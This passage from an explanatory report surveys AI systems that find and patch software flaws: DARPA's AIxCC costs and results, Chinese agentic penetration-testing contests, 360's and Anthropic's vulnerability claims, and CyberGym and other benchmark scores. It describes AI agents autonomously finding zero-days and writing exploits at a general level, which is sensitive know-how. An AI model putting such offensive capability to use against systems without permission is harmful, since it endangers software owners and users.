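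DARPA's figure for the average cost per success probably includes duplicates. Carney put the average at about $152, where a success could be a proof, a patch, an assessment or a bundle. The seven teams spent $359,000 in total, which implies about 2,360 successes. After removing duplicates, Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, including incorrect ones. Lacrosse alone submitted more than 1,200 proofs of a single flaw.

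A working patch cost much more. Atlantis's total spending works out to about $3,300 for each of its 31 accurate patches, and RoboDuck's to about $1,600 for each of its 20. These figures include the cost of finding the flaws but not the two years of building the systems. DARPA compared its $152 figure with bug bounties, the rewards companies pay people who report flaws, which range from hundreds of dollars to hundreds of thousands. The costs per patch are still within that range.

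### How much did the AI add?

Zhang and colleagues ran a parallel fuzzer, with no language model, on the harnesses that could reach the 63 flaws. They gave each harness 16 processor cores for up to six hours and repeated the test three times. The fuzzer found 34 flaws. It found 30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, where inputs more often have to follow a complicated format.

The contest machines found 22 flaws that the fuzzer missed. Fifteen were in delta scans, where the machines had access to the code changes. Others required input that random changes seldom produce, such as compressed data or a PDF file containing a form. Zhang and colleagues credit most of this advantage to language models, which could read the code and work out what input it required. Two teams also built fuzzers that target chosen lines of code, but in delta scans these found no flaws that the other teams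 missed.

So a fuzzer much like those of 2016 could find 32 of the 54 flaws that the machines found. Its task was easier in one respect, because the researchers ran it only on harnesses known to reach a flaw. Even so, Zhang and colleagues conclude that a machine applying standard methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

They also gave the true proofs and crash reports to two simple patching agents, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code and a basic agent taken from Atlantis. Together the agents could repair 36 of the 63 flaws. Two experts read the patches that had passed every automatic check and rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 and 26 of the other agent's 57. Some patches stopped an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions without fixing the error that caused it. Another stopped a crash in an image program but got the colors wrong at the edges.

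The better contest machines made fewer such mistakes, partly because they tested patches against several proofs. About 16 percent of Atlantis's patches and 21 percent of Buttercup's were still wrong. All of Shellphish's were right, but it submitted only 11. At these error rates, a maintainer would still have to read every patch before using it.

### How American was the result?

Two of the top three teams were partly Korean. Team Atlanta brought together Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two South Korean universities, KAIST and POSTECH. Theori's members came from the United States and South Korea. The other team, Trail of Bits, is a small company in New York.

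The rules barred government bodies of every country but allowed people of any nationality to take part. Each team needed at least one member who was a US citizen or permanent resident, and its official representative had to be one or the other. Chinese teams without such a member could not enter, so the results show nothing about how the best Chinese teams would have done.

The language models were more clearly American than the teams were. About 94 percent of the machines' spending on models went to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the rest went to Google and xAI. The organizers gave teams little reason to use open models, which anyone can download and run. Two teams trained versions of such models for the contest, but only Team Atlanta used one in the final.

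DARPA gave away much of whatever lead the machines represented by requiring finalists to release their code under an open-source license within two weeks. Commercial products and anything the teams had built before the contest were exempt. Four teams published their code on the day of the awards, and the other three were due to follow within 16 days. Chinese teams could therefore borrow from all seven machines, as some had borrowed from the 2016 machines, but they would still need access to American models and cloud services to run them as built.

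### Since the final

*OSS-CRS* (2026) reports that most of the released systems were largely unusable outside their own teams. Atlantis, for example, needed Microsoft's cloud and several other outside services. The paper presents a platform on which parts of different systems can run together on local computers. After moving Atlantis to the platform, the researchers used it to find ten new bugs in eight projects.

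The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), a branch of the Linux Foundation, took over OSS-CRS in April 2026, according to *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026). OpenSSF now also hosts FuzzingBrain. DARPA and its partner agency for health research had offered the teams another $1.4 million to bring their technology into important software. By February 2026, teams had found real bugs in the Linux kernel and the printing system CUPS, according to OpenSSF's *What's in the SOSS?* (2026). These are early signs that the systems are being used, mostly by the people who built them, but they don't show that maintainers have widely adopted the systems.

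Newer models have since reduced the need for much of the machines' complexity. OpenSSF's *CRSBench Results* describes a test of general coding agents on 51 flaws from the final, with three tries at each. An agent using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 47 and repaired 42. One using the Chinese model GLM-5.1 found 43 and repaired 35, for less than a fifth of the model fees. On a wider set of 304 flaws, the Claude agent found 244 and a fuzzer found 80. The agents had an easier task than the finalists, which had to handle dozens of projects unattended for six days. Details of some of the final's flaws were also online by October 2025, so the newer models may have been trained on them.

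A student contest continues the format on a much smaller scale, with a first prize of $500. In CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* (2026), teams from the United States, Canada, the Middle East and North Africa build software that finds and patches flaws in C and C++ programs. They use Team Atlanta's evaluation system and can start from working examples based on Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex.

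## Chinese contests for AI agents and a shared benchmark, 2025–2026

In November 2025, three months after the AIxCC final, Tencent held what it describes as China's first contest for AI agents that carry out a whole penetration test on their own. A penetration test is an attack on a running system, with the owner's permission, to find its weak points. Two more contests with AI agents followed in 2026. All three concentrated on attack, whereas AIxCC had rewarded repair more highly.

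| Contest | Target | Who knew of the flaws beforehand | Patching |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIxCC final, 2025 | Source code of open-source projects | The organizers, except for the zero-days | Worth three times as much as a proof |
| Tencent, November 2025 and April 2026 | Systems set up for the contest | The organizers | None described |
| Tianfu Cup, January 2026 | Products such as the iPhone 17 and Windows 11 | Nobody, except in a track for known flaws | None described |
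| Hong Kong, August 2026 | A simulated environment | The organizers | None described |

### Breaking into prepared systems

The first edition of Tencent's contest drew 238 teams with 518 members, according to Xi'an Jiaotong University's *XJTU team claims second place globally in AI cybersecurity hackathon*. Some came from Carnegie Mellon and Imperial College London. Their agents worked through 14 stages over seven days, and the rules tightly restricted hacking by hand. *Tsec-Hackathon*, Tencent Cloud's public archive of the contest, counts more than 800 teams over both editions, so the second probably had more than twice as many teams as the first. The top prize was 60,000 yuan, or about $8,400.

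The winner in April 2026, ai小分队 ("AI squad"), had come seventh in November. One of its agents managed the attack, others carried it out, and an observer watched without intervening, while seven language models competed for the work. Bytex came third even though it was the only team to solve every challenge, which cost 7,692 yuan (about $1,100). Its agents had no fixed roles and shared their findings on a common board, picking up tasks as they arose. In the first edition, the team Antix had come fourth with an agent that it said took only 100 lines of code. A program that short can do well only by relying mostly on the language model, so the contest probably tested the available models as much as the teams' engineering.

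Tencent published far more than the hosts of the Robot Hacking Games. Its archive links to leading teams' code and slides, and to every team's complete conversation logs from the second edition. None of the project descriptions mentions code from AIxCC, whose finalists had begun releasing their code in August 2025. Most descriptions are only a line long, so a team could have used some of that code without saying so. But the AIxCC systems relied on source code and fuzzing harnesses, so they would have been little help against a server that the attacker could see only from outside.

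The AI x Cybersecurity Challenge in Hong Kong had closer ties to the state. Hong Kong's Digital Policy Office and the Chinese Academy of Cyberspace Studies organized it with an industry association and China Mobile's Hong Kong subsidiary. *首届“人工智能网络安全挑战赛”决赛在中国香港举行* (2026), in the magazine 中国网信杂志, reports that 290 teams entered and 40 reached the final on August 23. Twenty of the finalists came from mainland China, 18 from Hong Kong and two from overseas, according to the Hong Kong Productivity Council's *40 Teams Gather in Hong Kong to Compete* (2026).

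In the final, agents gathered information about a system, looked for flaws and submitted flags. Some of the flaws had occurred in real software, while others were "simulated zero-day vulnerabilities", probably much like AIxCC's synthetic ones. The organizers advertised "autonomous defence" but listed only offensive abilities. They named no winner in their announcement, and the prizes totalled only HK$180,000 (about $23,000). Nearly half the finalists came from one city, so the event looks more like a regional search for talent than a test of China's best systems.

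### The Tianfu Cup and 360's claims

Only the Tianfu Cup required zero-days in real products. It returned in January 2026 after a two-year break, now under the Ministry of Public Security. VPNCentral's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* reports two new tracks, one for AI agents that hunt for vulnerabilities and one for reproducing known flaws. Total prize money was about $140,000, down from $1.9 million in 2021. The organizers blocked foreign visitors from the contest's website, took it offline afterwards and published no results, so outsiders cannot tell how many agents took part or how well they did.

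Most of what outsiders have heard about the result comes from 360 Digital Security Group, the part of Qihoo 360 that says it won. According to SecurityWeek's *Chinese Cybersecurity Firm’s AI Hacking Claims Draw Comparisons to Claude Mythos*, 360 said that a system of cooperating AI agents contributed to about half of the company's vulnerability discoveries at the contest. That falls short of what AIxCC required, since its systems had to work without human help.

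360 also said its AI had found nearly 1,000 vulnerabilities in total, more than 50 of them severe, in products including Windows, Microsoft Office and Android. In one example, an agent took minutes to find an Office flaw that had gone unnoticed for about eight years. 360's claim to have found a flaw in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, is doubtful because Microsoft credits researchers from Taiwan and South Korea with finding it. 360 may have found the flaw independently, but its totals need outside confirmation.

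Eugenio Benincasa, a researcher at ETH Zurich, analyzed these claims for Natto Thoughts, a group that studies Chinese cybersecurity. He thinks 360's system does not yet match the reasoning that Anthropic describes in its model Claude Mythos Preview and is closer to Google's Big Sleep, which speeds up separate stages of vulnerability research. Insurance Journal's *China’s 360 Hunts Software Flaws With AI, Echoing Mythos* reports that he told Bloomberg that AI is becoming "something closer to a scalable engine for vulnerability research", even if 360 is exaggerating.

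Benincasa also argues that China's reporting rules and the state's close ties to security firms could turn discoveries into intrusions more quickly than in the United States. The argument concerns who gets to use the flaws, so it could be right even if Chinese systems find fewer than American ones.

On June 24, 2026, 360 presented Tulongfeng, which its founder, Zhou Hongyi, called the "Chinese Mythos". The company said Tulongfeng had found 3,432 flaws and that the Chinese government had confirmed 105 of them, or about 3 percent. TechRadar's *Chinese cybersecurity company 360 unveils “China's version of Mythos”* points out that outsiders cannot check either number. By late October the claimed total had passed 15,000.

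Zhou was more modest about the underlying language models, saying, "Objectively speaking, domestic models still have a 20%-30% gap in base capability." TechRadar gives no basis for the 20%-30% estimate. The figure suited Zhou's sales pitch that a well-organized team of agents could make up for a weaker model, but a founder promoting a "Chinese Mythos" had little reason to invent a Chinese disadvantage.

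### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The main American evidence also began with a company describing its own system. On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-days across all major operating systems and browsers and could write exploits by itself. Anthropic did not release the model publicly. It launched Project Glasswing with 45 organizations, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, according to Tencent's *Discovering 33 zero-day vulnerabilities* (2026). In the same paper, Tencent claims that its own agents found 33 zero-days.

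Mozilla said Mythos had helped it find more than 270 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. Mozilla's count carries more weight than 360's totals because Mozilla maintains Firefox and can judge whether a reported flaw is real. But when SecurityWeek compared Anthropic's claims with 360's, it found only a few dozen flaws credited to Anthropic in public vulnerability records, and one credited specifically to Glasswing.

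### CyberGym

A benchmark gives a more direct comparison, because systems from both countries attempt the same tasks. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, launched the best-known one, CyberGym, in June 2025. It contains 1,507 real vulnerabilities from 188 software projects. In Level 1, the version that most companies report, an agent receives a program's source code and a description of a flaw that has already been fixed, and must write an input that triggers the flaw.

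In the earlier example, a program overruns its 64-byte space when a message is too long. The description might mention an overflow in the copying step. The agent would have to find that step in the code and write a message longer than 64 bytes that passes the program's other checks. The benchmark's server then runs the message on the versions from before and after the repair. The agent succeeds only if the old version crashes and the repaired one does not, because a crash in both means the agent triggered a different bug.

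This is a demanding test of reading code and building inputs, but unlike AIxCC, it does not require the agent to discover that a flaw exists or write a patch.

The highest reported score rose from about 20 percent to more than 99 percent in 16 months:

| Date | System | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Best combinations of agent and model at launch | Various | about 20% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic, US | 83.1% |
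| May 2026 | MDASH | Microsoft, US | 88.45% |
| Mid-August 2026 | Sangfor AI | Sangfor, China | 93.1% |
| Late August 2026 | AESIR | TrendAI, part of Japan's Trend Micro | 97% |
| September 11, 2026 | Tiangong | Ant Group, China | 98.5% |
| October 30, 2026 | Tulongfeng | 360, China | 99.4% |

The dates are those of the announcements or news reports. Microsoft's score comes from *CyberGym Benchmark*, a reference page, and TrendAI's from Gibson's *TrendAI ranks first on CyberGym Agentic AI Security Benchmark* (2026). 360 ran Tulongfeng three times and scored between 99.27 and 99.47 percent, according to 财经网's *刷新世界纪录！360图龙锋以99.4%漏洞挖掘成功率登顶CyberGym* (2026), a company publicity text. China Mobile's TieYing scored 96.35 percent in November. State media called this first place, but only among telecom operators and state-owned companies (ChinaTechNews, *How Did China Mobile's AI Agent Score*, 2026).

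Chinese systems took most of the new records after the spring. These records are not a ranking of countries, because an entry usually combines a language model with an agent that somebody else built around it. Mythos Preview was scored without an elaborate agent, but most of the Chinese entries that passed it had one.

Fudan University's entry shows how much an agent can add to its underlying model. Its Whitzard system came second in mid-August with 91.2 percent, using only DeepSeek-v4-Flash, a Chinese model. *复旦“白泽”跻身CyberGym榜单全球第二* (江, 2026) puts this 14.5 percent above DeepSeek's own result, probably meaning percentage points. An earlier version of Whitzard scored 68.9 percent. The model fees for all 1,507 tasks were less than 5,000 yuan, or about 46 US cents a task.

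The Chinese security firm NSFOCUS instead kept its agent the same and changed the model. The agent solved 1,411 tasks (93.63 percent) with GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Zhipu, and 1,432 (95.02 percent) with the newer GLM-5.3. The gain was only 1.4 percentage points, though there was not much room left for improvement. In 69 of the 96 failures in the GLM-5.2 run, the agent's input crashed both versions of the program.

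Some Chinese systems combine several models. Ant Group's system, which combined its own model with DeepSeek V4 Pro and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max, topped the CyberGym leaderboard with 98.5 percent, according to 钛媒体's *蚂蚁集团AI安全实验室登顶CyberGym榜单，漏洞验证成功率98.5%*. Two weeks later, 快科技's *中国模型首登CyberGym榜首！阿里自研AI安全模型实现“小强”突破* (2026) reported that Alibaba's security model was the first Chinese model to lead CyberGym, with 88.9 percent. Both reports can be right only if Alibaba led a separate ranking of models.

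Small differences between top scores mean little in any case. The US security company depthfirst argues in *Graduating from CyberGym Level 1* that developers tune their systems to a fixed public test, and that the gap between 90 and 95 percent may reflect this tuning more than skill. It also found tasks in which the description, the patch and the expected answer did not agree. If such tasks are common, a score above 99 percent is a reason to suspect tuning. depthfirst recommends broader tests such as CyberGym-E2E, from the same Berkeley group. Its 920 tasks require agents to find, prove and patch flaws, which is much closer to what AIxCC required.

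### Other tests of the same models

Chinese models appear weaker when the task goes beyond reproducing a flaw. In August 2026, Zhipu said GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models, Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, on CyberGym. GLM-5.3 did worse than Western models on other security and coding benchmarks, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). Zhipu also claimed that the model found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 real projects, some of them about 40 years old.

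Irregular, an AI security research firm, tested GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and the model completed three at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had seen from an openly available model, but still behind the leading models.

The widest gap appeared in a government evaluation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their tests included ExploitBench, in which a model must develop a complete exploit for a given vulnerability, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that Kimi K3 scored 32.2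 percent overall, while the top US models, which the agencies did not name, averaged 76.2 percent. This result covers only one Chinese model, and GLM-5.3 came out a few weeks later.

A test of attacks on websites found almost no gap between American and Chinese models. BB Arena's *Which AI models can find and prove real vulnerabilities?*, updated on November 25, 2026, gives agents 100 private targets without source code or hints. Claude Opus 5 solved 22, while Grok 4.6, from the American company xAI, and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash solved 21 each. GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.1 Pro, another Chinese model, solved 12 each.

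CyberArena most resembles the Cyber Grand Challenge, because its agents attack and patch at the same time. Researchers from Berkeley, two other University of California campuses, the group 2077AI and elsewhere ran 466 matches between 12 models, according to 机器之心's *网络安全的AlphaGo时刻，或从这466场Agent对局开始* (2026). Each match has three 20-minute rounds, scored equally on capturing the opponent's flags, protecting one's own and keeping the service working. GPT-5.6 Sol came first with 78.6 points, followed by Claude Opus 5 with 73.8 and GLM-5.3 with 68.5. The top two models, both American, won more than 80 percent of their matches, while no other model won more than 59 percent.

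GLM-5.3 finished about 3.5 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, the predecessor of Opus 5. That would put GLM-5.3 roughly one model generation behind Anthropic. It cost $4.70 a match, compared with $30.60 for Opus 5 and $17.70 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But the three leaders ran inside different agents, so here too the scores do not measure the models alone.

The matches also showed differences between the models that may not appear in a fixed test. GPT-5.6 Sol, Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.3 could all solve the same 30 challenges when nobody was defending the target. By the third round of a match, when opponents were patching, they captured the flag on those challenges only 52, 37 and 35 percent of the time, respectively.

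Fast patching gave GPT-5.6 Sol much of its advantage. It typically installed its first patch after 2.3 minutes, while the other models' typical times ranged from 3.9 to 12.3 minutes. In one match, it took a flag from Opus 4.8 after 0.7 minutes and patched the flaw in its own copy half a minute later. Opus 4.8 had found the same flaw and two variants, but waited to install all three fixes together, at 18.9 minutes.
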